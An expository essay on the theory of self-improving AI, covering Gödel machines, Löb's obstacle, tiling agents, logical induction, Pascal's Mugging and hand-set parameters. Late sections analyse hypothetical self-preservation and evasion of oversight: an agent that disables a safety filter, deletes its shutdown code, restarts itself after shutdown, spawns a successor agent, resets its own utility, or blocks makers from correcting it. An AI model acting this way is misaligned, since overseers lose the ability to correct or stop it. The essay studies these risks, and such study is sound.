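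Strategies that use a reflective oracle form a large class that does contain its own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this class to study agents that know neither the game nor the other players. Each agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They proved that in any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best response approaches one over time. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

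Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns players who simply maximise expected reward without random experiments. They prove that case for known, repeated games. They also show that Self-AIXI, an agent from a 2023 paper by Elliot Catt and others, can belong to its own class of strategies. Self-AIXI chooses only its current action. It predicts its later actions from its past behaviour, as it would predict anything else, instead of planning them.

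Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such results. One, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns a game like Matching Pennies with a small random real number added to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomise and can't learn to predict one another. The theorem doesn't apply to the reflective class, which is countable and so excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. A physical agent that rounds its numbers couldn't control ties so precisely, so it's unclear how much of the convergence would survive.

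The results for several players also require them all to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and in a game with several equilibria, different oracles can select different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for separate agents, but more reasonable for one agent that models itself and its surroundings. That agent's predictions can still converge if the real world contains no oracle, because the class of worlds it considers includes every computable world.

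A self-improving agent seems to be in this better position, since its designers could give every version the same oracle. But real versions could use only provisional answers from a program that approaches the oracle, and a later version with more computing power would get different ones, so the versions could disagree about one another after an upgrade. Thompson sampling has a further drawback here because it sometimes acts on an unlikely hypothesis, and an agent that does this with its own code might make a change it can't undo.

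### Predicting the agent and the world together

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its own behaviour and about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two. Each hypothesis is a program that models a whole universe and produces the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. The agent learns about itself by the same Bayesian updating it uses for everything else.

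In this framework, an agent's choices are evidence about other agents like it. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. Suppose the agent instead expects the copy to make the same choice 95 per cent of the time. It then cooperates, because its expected score is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points if it cooperates and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 if it defects.

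A universal prior favours universes where the agent and its environment are connected by shared parts, because a program can describe those parts once. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing a universe with two copies takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse them, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, on every reference machine, the prior includes universes where the agent and its environment have arbitrarily strong connections of this kind. A self-improving agent could use these connections to predict successors that inherit most of its code.

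The connections can also reinforce a false belief. The dogmatic prior described earlier makes an agent think that departing from its policy will cause permanent punishment. An embedded agent can instead believe that departing would be evidence that it already lives in a bad universe, and it would never test this belief either.

The framework can use reflective oracles, but it also introduces an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the mixture's own predictions, and the mixture covers programs that can consult the oracle. A consistent version provably exists, as with reflective oracles.

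| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The next bit, according to the mixture |
| Probability lost to programs that never finish | The oracle divides it among the outputs | It stays missing, as in M |
| Priors available to the agents | Different agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
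| Number of questions | Unlimited | Limited for each bit of output |
| Planning | Any distance ahead | A limited number of steps, with approximate values |

With either oracle, an agent's hypotheses include universes that contain the agent itself, provided that the rest of the universe is a program with access to the same oracle. The agent's predictions about what it will see and do therefore converge to the truth. The missing probability in the second column can stand for the universe ending along with the agent, so the agent can represent its own death.

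Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. If the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, there is a reference machine and a computable environment for which it never settles on the best response, even by its own beliefs. This result also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture from the 2023 paper. If the planning distance grows without limit and the errors shrink to zero, agents converge on strategies that are nearly best by their own beliefs, though those beliefs may be false.

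The framework only partly addresses Bensinger's other two complaints. The agent still maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, so it could gain by taking control of that signal. Unlike AIXI's formula, the framework includes hypotheses in which a rewrite changes the agent's later behaviour. An agent that plans one step ahead and predicts the rest from its model of itself could therefore give a low value to a rewrite that would make its later choices random. But it would need evidence about what such rewrites do, and the convergence theorems assume that the agent keeps following the same decision rule.

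No computer can run these agents exactly, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that practical approximations will probably lose the grain of truth. It also leaves open how an agent can safely change its decision rule or goals while staying faithful to its previous version's goals.

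## Deciding whether a rewrite is an improvement

The universal prior assigns probabilities to what an agent may observe, but the value of a rewrite also depends on what the new code will do. Suppose an agent considers a new routine that runs twice as fast as the old one and returns the same answers until an internal counter passes 2^63. An agent with unlimited time to think would deduce this flaw from the code with certainty. A real agent hasn't traced every case, so it needs a probability for the statement "the two routines always agree", and the universal prior can't supply one.

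The agent could test the routine and treat the results as data, but ordinary tests would not reveal a flaw that appears only when a counter reaches 2^63. A counter that goes up once every nanosecond takes about 292 years to get there. After a million passes, a good predictor would be confident that the routine will pass the next test, even though the flaw remains.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

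One way to settle such questions is to demand a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for a proof that some new program would do better, and once it finds one, the new program can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The proofs start from six groups of axioms:

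| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what computations and actions cost |
| Environment | Which probability distributions might produce the inputs |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting code and memory |
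| Utility | What the machine should maximise, such as expected total reward over its lifetime |

The machine can hold a full description of its own code without circularity, because a program can print its own text. It can also read part of its memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem, so it can run a program and record the result when that is quicker than deriving it.

The proof search is Levin search applied to programs that write proofs. AIXItl instead lists proofs in order of length, so it takes far longer to find a long, repetitive proof that a short program could write.

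Before it switches, the machine must prove a target theorem of this form for a specific time t in the near future:

utility of switching to the new program at t > utility of continuing with the current code at t

While the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring a total reward of 100, but the searcher would find one tomorrow that brings 120, and waiting reduces the reward by 1. Continuing is then worth 119, so the machine can't prove that switching now is better unless its axioms prove falsehoods. Schmidhuber calls a switch "globally optimal" if the machine has proved that it is better than continuing. The term is relative to the machine's utility function, its axioms and its current searcher. A better rewrite that the searcher would never find doesn't affect the comparison.

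The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only prove which is higher. It might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. It could also change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, either because the axioms are too weak or the proof is too long for its time and memory. Some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable. He argues that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt software because of test results, and some of those changes are real improvements. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also relied on evidence. It let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the changes that experience had not shown to speed up its rewards.

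The designer supplies the Gödel machine's starting assumptions about its environment. Schmidhuber's options include all computable distributions, all limit-computable ones, the speed prior, and an environment that is predictable in every detail. The machine can therefore use a universal prior as an axiom, but it does not replace one. It could also start with AIXItl as its method of choosing actions. If pressing a lever brought a steady reward, the machine might find a short proof that pressing it at once is better than completing AIXItl's enormous preliminary search. That rewrite would change how the machine computes its decisions, but not its assumptions about the environment.

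Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still prove false statements. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". A proof guarantees an improvement only if what the axioms prove is true, and the machine can't establish that from its own axioms.

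### Löb's theorem and the successor

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose a parent agent and its successor each take an action only after proving in the proof system T that it is safe. The parent wants to prove that building the successor is safe.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
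2. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the parent needs the principle "if T proves an action safe, it is safe".
3. The parent relies only on T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the principle for a particular action only if T can already prove that action safe.

If T proved the principle for all actions at once, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. The parent could still check the successor's actions one at a time, but a more capable successor is useful largely because it will find actions the parent can't foresee.

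Löb's theorem holds for any statement S. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Using Gödel's method of self-reference, one can write a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does, because it can check its own proofs. Together with what L says, this gives a proof of S.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
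3. T also proves "if T proves S, then S", by assumption. So it proves "if T proves L, then S".
4. That sentence is L. T has now proved L, and by step 1 it proves S.

Limiting the length of the proofs does not by itself avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols, which can help agents cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, such a proof would make its own conclusion true. The bounded theorem implies that the proof exists if k is large enough, so both copies cooperate. Self-fulfilling proofs are dangerous in a safety check, because a harmful rewrite doesn't become safe when an agent proves that it is.

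A Gödel machine faces the obstacle when a new program would accept further rewrites based on its own proofs. Schmidhuber correctly points out that the target theorem already covers the effects of all later rewrites, but this doesn't give the machine a way to prove the theorem. The machine may still be able to prove that a plain speed-up is an improvement, because it can compare two versions that make the same choices without deciding whether the statements they later prove are true.

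### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff addressed the problem in a 2013 draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

One solution is a ladder of proof systems, which lets an agent approve a finite number of successors. The bottom system contains ordinary arithmetic, and each higher system adds the axiom that everything provable in the system below it is true. An agent on level 100 can trust a successor on level 99, which can trust one on level 98. After a hundred rewrites, the agent reaches the bottom and can't approve another successor this way. Each version also reasons with weaker axioms than its parent, and the designers must choose the starting level by hand.

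Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid this descent. One method adds an unspecified number κ to the logic. If the successor proves that something is safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Parent and successor can then use the same system, because neither has a definite level that must drop. They call this only a partial solution to the puzzle of how a rational agent should trust itself. They also extend the results to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and very crudely to probabilistic ones. They leave open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide what to approve.

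*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in many game theory and computer science models. These logics assume that agents know whatever they can prove, know the consequences of what they know, and know that they know it. If such an agent can also form sentences about itself, Löb's theorem follows, and adding the assumption that knowledge is always true leads to a contradiction. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid this obstacle.

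A commenter on LessWrong suggested leaving the proof searcher fixed and letting it rewrite only the program that acts in the world. The searcher could then find many speed-ups without having to trust a new version of itself. But the acting program might damage the searcher's hardware or be able to alter it. A searcher that accounted for this would again have to reason about changes to itself.

### Critics of the proof-based approach

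Some critics thought this research separated self-modification too sharply from ordinary learning. One graduate student argued in an online discussion that almost all learning is self-modification, since existing programs change themselves whenever they learn. He doubted that an AI could prove its rewrites safe, or would need to, and he expected general AI research to solve most of the underlying problems along the way.

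A defender replied that the aim was to make a billion rewrites with no significant independent chance of failure at each one. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the agent, the chance of ruin over a billion rewrites would be about 63 per cent. Another participant noted that the risks need not be equal, and that if they were 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, the total would stay below 2 per cent. The defender asked why the risks should fall so fast.

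The graduate student suggested a statistical approach instead, using a measure of the agent's quality that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe. Each rewrite may raise or lower the measure but must not lower its expected value. An agent that starts at 0.95 then has an expected quality of at least 0.95 at every later time. Since quality can't exceed 1, the probability that it is still above 0 must also be at least 0.95. The agent can therefore take some risk with each rewrite, and the total risk of catastrophe stays at or below 5% however many rewrites it makes. But nobody in the discussion could say what the measure would be or how an agent would know that a rewrite doesn't lower its expected value. Tests can't establish this if the agent later faces different conditions.

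The critics are right that the line between learning and rewriting is blurred, and that formal proof is only one way to control accumulated risk. The distinction still matters for safety because a rewrite can change the test that every later rewrite must pass, whereas ordinary learning usually leaves the learning procedure in place, so further data can correct a mistake.

### Trust without proof

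Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to study agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. Their agents use Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent judges each action by its prior rather than its updated beliefs.

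In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Suppose its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, so that it gets the same result whether it forces itself to act in some way or simply acts that way. Then for any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it does equally well, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could plan every response in advance. If the earlier self has already made all the later self's decisions, the question of whether to trust the later self doesn't arise.

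The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other press is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It therefore presses red, although always pressing green would earn more, and this would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

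Demski and colleagues prove that this version, too, has no reason to modify itself if it meets several assumptions that rule out such failures. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger another modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice accurately, or overestimate it, before working out that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The restriction on self-modification reflects a limit on learning, since an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in any finite time. The theorem also measures utility by the agent's own prior, so an agent with a mistaken prior could meet the assumptions and still keep a bad design.

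### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method called logical induction, which sets probabilities for the results of unfinished calculations as if they were market prices. A contract on the statement "the new routine agrees with the old one on input 5,000" pays $1 if it is true. A price of 90 cents represents a probability of 90 per cent.

The older standard for rational belief is that an agent should never accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. No agent with limited time can meet this standard when the bets are about mathematics, because someone who has computed more can always win money from it. Logical induction requires only that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can have unlimited possible gains while its possible losses stay below a fixed limit.

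Under this criterion, the prices settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a fast program lists true statements with longer and longer proofs. The statements' prices when they come up will approach $1, even if no one has had time to find the proofs. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements at a discount. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future prices approximately, which does not conflict with Löb's theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that its limiting probabilities dominate M on sequences of bits, so the method extends the universal prior's coverage to logical questions.

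The method is computable but extremely slow. It simulates a growing collection of traders and, at each step, searches for prices at which their combined strategy can make almost no profit. Its main guarantees concern the long run and give no useful limit on how long it takes to learn a particular pattern. A trader may profit from the agent's mistakes for a while before the prices improve. These mistakes matter little in a market that lasts forever, but an early one is serious if it leads the agent to accept a bad rewrite.

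Demski and colleagues add that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to compute. An updateless agent that judges its actions by those beliefs would therefore behave almost arbitrarily. Such an agent would also have to treat its current beliefs as an observation, but a sentence listing them all is much longer than any sentence to which the inductor has so far assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version that deals with this size problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would give a realistic theorem about trust.

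### Statistical certificates and bounded guarantees

Recent work gives up certainty in exchange for checks that a machine can carry out. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that a rewrite improves performance on a specified evaluation. One part of the system proposes changes and another tests them, with a limit on the total risk of error over the whole series of rewrites. For instance, if the limit were 5 per cent, the system could allow a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the first proposal, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on, halving each time. The total would never exceed 5 per cent, however many proposals the system tested. But the risk allowed for the tenth would be only about 0.005 per cent, so the system would need much stronger evidence to accept it.

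Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on ImageNet-100, an image-classification task, where the system accepted one new version of a model and then rejected a second version trained from it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are little evidence of how it would perform over a long chain of rewrites. The certificate covers only the evaluation that its designers chose, so it has the weakness that the defender of proofs identified. If conditions change after the test, the error budget no longer limits the real risk. Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also test rewrites instead of proving them better.

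*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop in which a checker accepts or rejects each proposed change. If programs may run for any length of time, no checker can guarantee both reliability and progress for every agent. Designers can recover both guarantees by limiting the agent to a finite set of proposals and bounding the evaluation. The paper also shows that an agent can improve on a substitute measure while its true performance falls, even if its goals never change. A better substitute can't completely close the gap between the two when the agent's reasoning is unbounded and refers to itself.

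Similarly, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Löb's obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. This standard is reasonable if people can reverse the system's rewrites. It offers weaker protection against a successor that behaves well during the period and causes irreversible harm later, and someone still has to choose the length of the period.

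### Whether a program can outgrow itself

Some sceptics have argued that no method of checking rewrites will help, because a machine can't improve itself without limit. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that researchers called the contrary belief the "bootstrap fallacy", after decades in which learning programs made early progress and then stalled. A mathematical version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. If a program runs without any input from outside, then

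K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + K(t) + c

You can reproduce the state from just the program, the number t, and a short routine that runs the program for t steps. The constant c is the length of that routine. After 10^18 steps, K(t) is at most about 60 bits, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends. An agent with a million bits of code could therefore rewrite itself for decades with no outside input and gain fewer than a hundred bits of complexity, not counting c.

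Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2008 essay, *Complexity and Intelligence*. The essay states that a closed system can't increase in complexity at all, which omits the term K(t). A very short program that counts upwards will eventually reach numbers that take a thousand bits to describe. But this growth is so slow that the correction barely affects Yudkowsky's main point, that complexity in this sense does not measure ability.

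Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. The civilisation as a whole has a complexity of about 400 bits. A single human brain has far more, because specifying that particular brain takes a great deal of information, yet the civilisation would be far more capable. An agent could also raise its complexity by storing random bits, without becoming more intelligent.

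The sceptics' strongest evidence is the halting problem. A program that correctly determines whether each program of up to N bits halts must itself have a complexity of at least about N bits, but adding complexity doesn't necessarily make a program better at the task. *Complexity and Intelligence* also argues that looking at the outside world would rarely help, since a closed system with enough memory could simulate every observation it might make and its own reaction to each. A light in the sky that flashed the answers to halting questions would help only an agent that already had some reason to trust it.

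Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a self-improving mind can do without sensory input. It should not be able to find the busy beaver number BB(100), for example. But this limit is far above anything a human civilisation could reach. A real agent also has sensors, so it isn't a closed system.

Hall uses Solomonoff induction to argue against a ceiling on self-improvement. Because the ideal predictor is uncomputable and there seems to be no barrier to approximating it ever more closely, no theorem can show that improvement must stop at a fixed level. This is compatible with Putnam's argument that some computable sequence defeats the whole line of an agent's versions, since the agent can keep learning new patterns without ever learning all of them. Hall's preferred evidence is the scientific community, which has continued to learn despite the limits of its individual members. In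 2007, the record of self-improving programs still favoured the sceptics, but the recent, partly human-driven acceleration at Anthropic weakens that evidence.

The 400-bit civilisation also shows why limiting complexity would not make rewrites easier to judge. The civilisation would fail to predict other 400-bit programs, whatever it tried. Likewise, a successor could have a shorter description than its parent and still do things that the parent could discover only by running it.

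## Whether parameters set by hand are unsafe in a superintelligence

If an agent can't foresee what its successors will do, its designers may want to impose a rule that restrains every version. They might cap how much any outcome can be worth, or tell the agent to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Engineers often set numbers like these by hand and adjust them when the results are bad. Yudkowsky has argued that this practice becomes dangerous once a system can become more intelligent than its makers. His argument arose from a problem with the universal prior itself, and most of the proposed fixes for that problem involve setting a parameter by hand.

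### Pascal's Mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number vastly larger than Dai's 3^^^3. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a universal prior bases the story's probability on the length of its description, and a short program can compute 3^^^^3. If the whole story, including the higher universe and the stranger's powers, takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10^−301. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still leaves an enormous number, so the expected deaths outweigh the five dollars and everything else on Earth.

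Yudkowsky worried about an AI that runs some bounded version of Solomonoff induction. A person would dismiss a stranger's implausible threat to harm a huge number of people, but the AI would act on its calculation, and tiny probabilities of vast stakes would determine the result.

The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky considers the wager easy to answer, since for every possible god there is another who rewards the opposite behaviour, and the infinite rewards cancel. Several commenters said the same about the stranger, who might kill the people because the victim paid. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would calculate both probabilities and that nothing forces them to be exactly equal. Even a difference of one part in 2^googolplex, multiplied by 3^^^^3, leaves a number that dwarfs any ordinary concern.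 (A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.)

Pascal's mugging can arise without a mugger, because an AI that generates its own hypotheses will come across some in which an ordinary act, such as typing a certain string of letters, decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. Some commenters proposed a policy of never giving in to threats, which would discourage muggers but would not help with these hypotheses.

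The problem arises only when the stakes are something like a googolplex, which would take a description of about a googol bits to offset. In a 2013 sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calculates that a promise to save only a googol lives loses its force if the story behind it takes more than 332 bits to describe, because 2^−332 is about 10^−100. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so decisions about ordinary large-scale risks avoid this problem.

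### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that it can leave expected utilities undefined as well as cause a single bad decision. An agent calculates the expected utility of an action by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. With infinitely many hypotheses, the sum has a definite value only if it converges. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a computable utility function gives convergent sums under a universal prior if and only if the function is bounded.

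In the theorem, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one, k. It gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the known results, and a program can calculate a lower limit for each of these probabilities. The proof has four steps:

1. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on input k, among those that finish. Like the busy beaver numbers, B outgrows every computable function.
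2. For each of these programs, construct a hypothesis that repeats all the known results and, on any new input, returns something whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output. Such a result exists because the utility function is unbounded.
3. A program can calculate how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses might shrink.
4. B therefore outpaces the shrinking probabilities infinitely often, and at those points probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

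Step 2 also explains why more data would not help. However much data the agent has seen, some hypotheses fit all of it and imply that its next action has enormous stakes.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with the world repeatedly and compare whole policies. If an agent's utility is a computable, unbounded function of what it perceives, it has no way to choose between policies by expected utility. Someone later offered a case that seemed to contradict the 2007 theorem, in a LessWrong post called *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*. A commenter pointed out that the post chose which worlds to count as possible, whereas the theorem requires positive probability for every computable function that fits the data. Restricting the hypotheses is a real way out, but the result is no longer a universal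 prior.

de Blanc lists three other ways out. Designers could use a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. They could use an uncomputable one, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. They could also define utility over the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions. The theorem would not then apply, though the sums might still fail to converge.

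A real computer adds up only finitely many terms, so it always gets an answer, but the answer can depend on where it stops. If the terms for and against an action are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, the running totals are −2, 2, −6, 10 and so on, and the recommendation reverses with each additional hypothesis. A self-improving agent whose later versions consider more hypotheses could reverse its decision about the same action at every upgrade.

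### The argument against patches

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter called Konrad said that some hack was unavoidable because something has to be hard-coded. Yudkowsky agreed that every agent has code but wanted the code to be elegant. He wrote that local patches for specific problems are "guaranteed to fail" once an AI is stronger than its makers and won't let them change it.

Another commenter, Rolf, argued that if an AI falls for a paradox early in its self-improvement, its makers can shut it down or patch it, but that once the AI can outwit them, it will try to block any change that would keep it from its current goals. He added that a design that needs constant patching early on probably lacks something fundamental, and that this gap will cause another failure when it is too late to patch.

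In the wiki entry *Ad-hoc hack (alignment theory)*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a hack as a special case added to a part of the AI that should have a simple structure. He advises against hacks in advanced agents for the same reasons that engineers avoid them in cryptography and space probes. He allows them in research, since a strange design that produces the desired behaviour at least proves that the behaviour is possible and may suggest a better design.

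The entry *patch resistant* predicts that whatever engineers had to patch until it worked at one level of ability will probably break at a higher level. One reason, described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is that if designers penalise the agent's favourite plan, it may next choose the most similar plan that avoids the penalty. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example: Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found winning strategies for a naval war game, and after the rules changed it found similar strategies that were still legal.

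None of these texts sets out a full argument about numbers set by hand, so it has to be reconstructed from the short remarks:

1. Designers choose a number because the agent behaves acceptably with it in the situations they can test.
2. A much more capable agent will have options that nobody tested.
3. If the number leads to bad behaviour there, the agent may be able to stop people from changing it.
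4. The agent may have no reason to correct the number itself.

The first two steps apply to any engineered system, and the third depends on the agent's goals. The fourth may seem surprising, because one might expect a superintelligence to notice and fix a badly chosen number.

Some people in the discussion doubted that elegance was the answer. One commenter agreed with Rolf about patches but did not want an AI's sanity to depend on any single part, however well proven its safety. Yudkowsky remarked that his own brain, a messy design, had survived years of reading about moral paradoxes. Others replied that evolution had tested the brain over a very long time and eliminated the serious failures. Even so, they said, many people under Stalin had learned to torture and murder. The brain shows that a patchwork can be fairly robust, but it became robust through countless failures, and a single failure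 in a superintelligence may kill its makers.

### Which mistakes an agent would keep

An agent has to judge a proposed prior using the one it has. Suppose it believes that the next bit will be a 1 with probability 0.9, and a rival prior gives 0.5. The agent compares their average log loss, in bits per observation:

| | Loss with 0.9 | Loss with 0.5 | Effect of switching to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
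| If 90% of bits are 1s, as the agent believes | 0.47 | 1.00 | Loses 0.53 |
| If 50% of bits are 1s | 1.74 | 1.00 | Saves 0.74 |

The agent believes the first row, so it expects to lose 0.53 bits per observation by switching. If the second row is true, it will reject a change that would have saved 0.74 bits. Greater intelligence would let it do this calculation faster but would not change the result.

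The agent can still correct this mistake from data, without a rewrite, if it sees enough of the bits and its prior includes the hypothesis that half of them are 1s. But an agent that pays Pascal's mugger never sees a prediction fail, because the people it believes it has saved live outside the observable universe.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, similarly distinguishes gaps in ability from wrong goals. A self-improving AI that has trouble with general relativity will probably learn it as its general ability grows. But an AI with the wrong goals would keep them, because it would judge any change by its present goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yudkowsky adds that a Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior, so self-improvement might not correct a vulnerability to Pascal's Mugging.

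Early accidents can become permanent in a similar way. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* considers processes that revise themselves until they reach a state they would no longer change. If an error puts such a process into any stable state, the process stays there. For example, someone trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with individual freedom could drop one of the two values. The remaining values would be easier to reconcile and would give no reason to restore the dropped one.

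In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied formally when an agent would want to change itself. In one model, each action also selects the policy the agent will follow at the next step; in the other, it also selects the agent's next utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

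An agent that fails the second condition judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that resets its utility function. It can set its utility permanently to the maximum, and then only has to stop anyone from undoing the change. An agent that fails the first condition assumes its present policy will continue whatever it does, so it may damage itself by accident. For agents that meet both conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which could also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

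The theorem assumes that the agent already chooses the best actions according to its utility function, and this condition matters for rules set by hand. Suppose designers add a separate filter that blocks certain plans. The agent's favourite plan is worth 80, the best plan the filter allows is worth 50, and disabling the filter reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the agent can disable the filter, it gains 29 by doing so. The entry *patch resistant* describes a similar case, in which an AI deletes the code for its shutdown button because it can achieve more by staying on. When its makers add a penalty for deleting the code, it writes a new function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise that too, it builds a separate agent to carry on its work.

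The agent will instead protect a number inside the utility function, even a wrong one, because any other number scores worse under that function. Everitt and colleagues don't let the agent change its beliefs, so their theorem doesn't cover the prior, but the calculation with 0.9 and 0.5 gives a similar result. Designers could therefore lose a good hand-set number if they put it in a filter, or be stuck with a bad one if they put it in the prior or the utility function.

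### Penalising computation

The repairs for Pascal's Mugging show how hard it is to choose such a rule well. In his original post, Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory, as the speed priors do for time. A program that simulates 3^^^^3 people one by one takes at least 3^^^^3 steps. If its weight is inversely proportional to its running time, the penalty cancels out the number of people at stake. Yudkowsky calls this "a hack that solves the problem" but asks whether explanations that need more computing really are less likely.

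The penalty may lead the agent to believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. Suppose a program that computes real galaxies takes 2^400 steps, while one that produces the same telescope images from a backdrop takes 2^300 steps but is 60 bits longer. M gives the real galaxies 2^60 times as much weight as the backdrop. Dividing each weight by the running time gives the backdrop 2^40 times as much weight as the real galaxies, or about a trillion times as much. No telescope could correct this, because both programs predict the same images. Yudkowsky also mentions a universe that contains only a rough simulation of one's own mind. An agent with a similar belief might conclude that people stop existing when it isn't observing them, and give no weight to what happens to them.

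The penalty also fails for some utility functions. If an agent's utility is whatever number appears on a screen, a program can print "3^^^^3" in a few steps, so the stakes are enormous and the penalty is negligible. The penalty protects only agents whose utility depends on things that take a program many steps to compute.

### The leverage penalty

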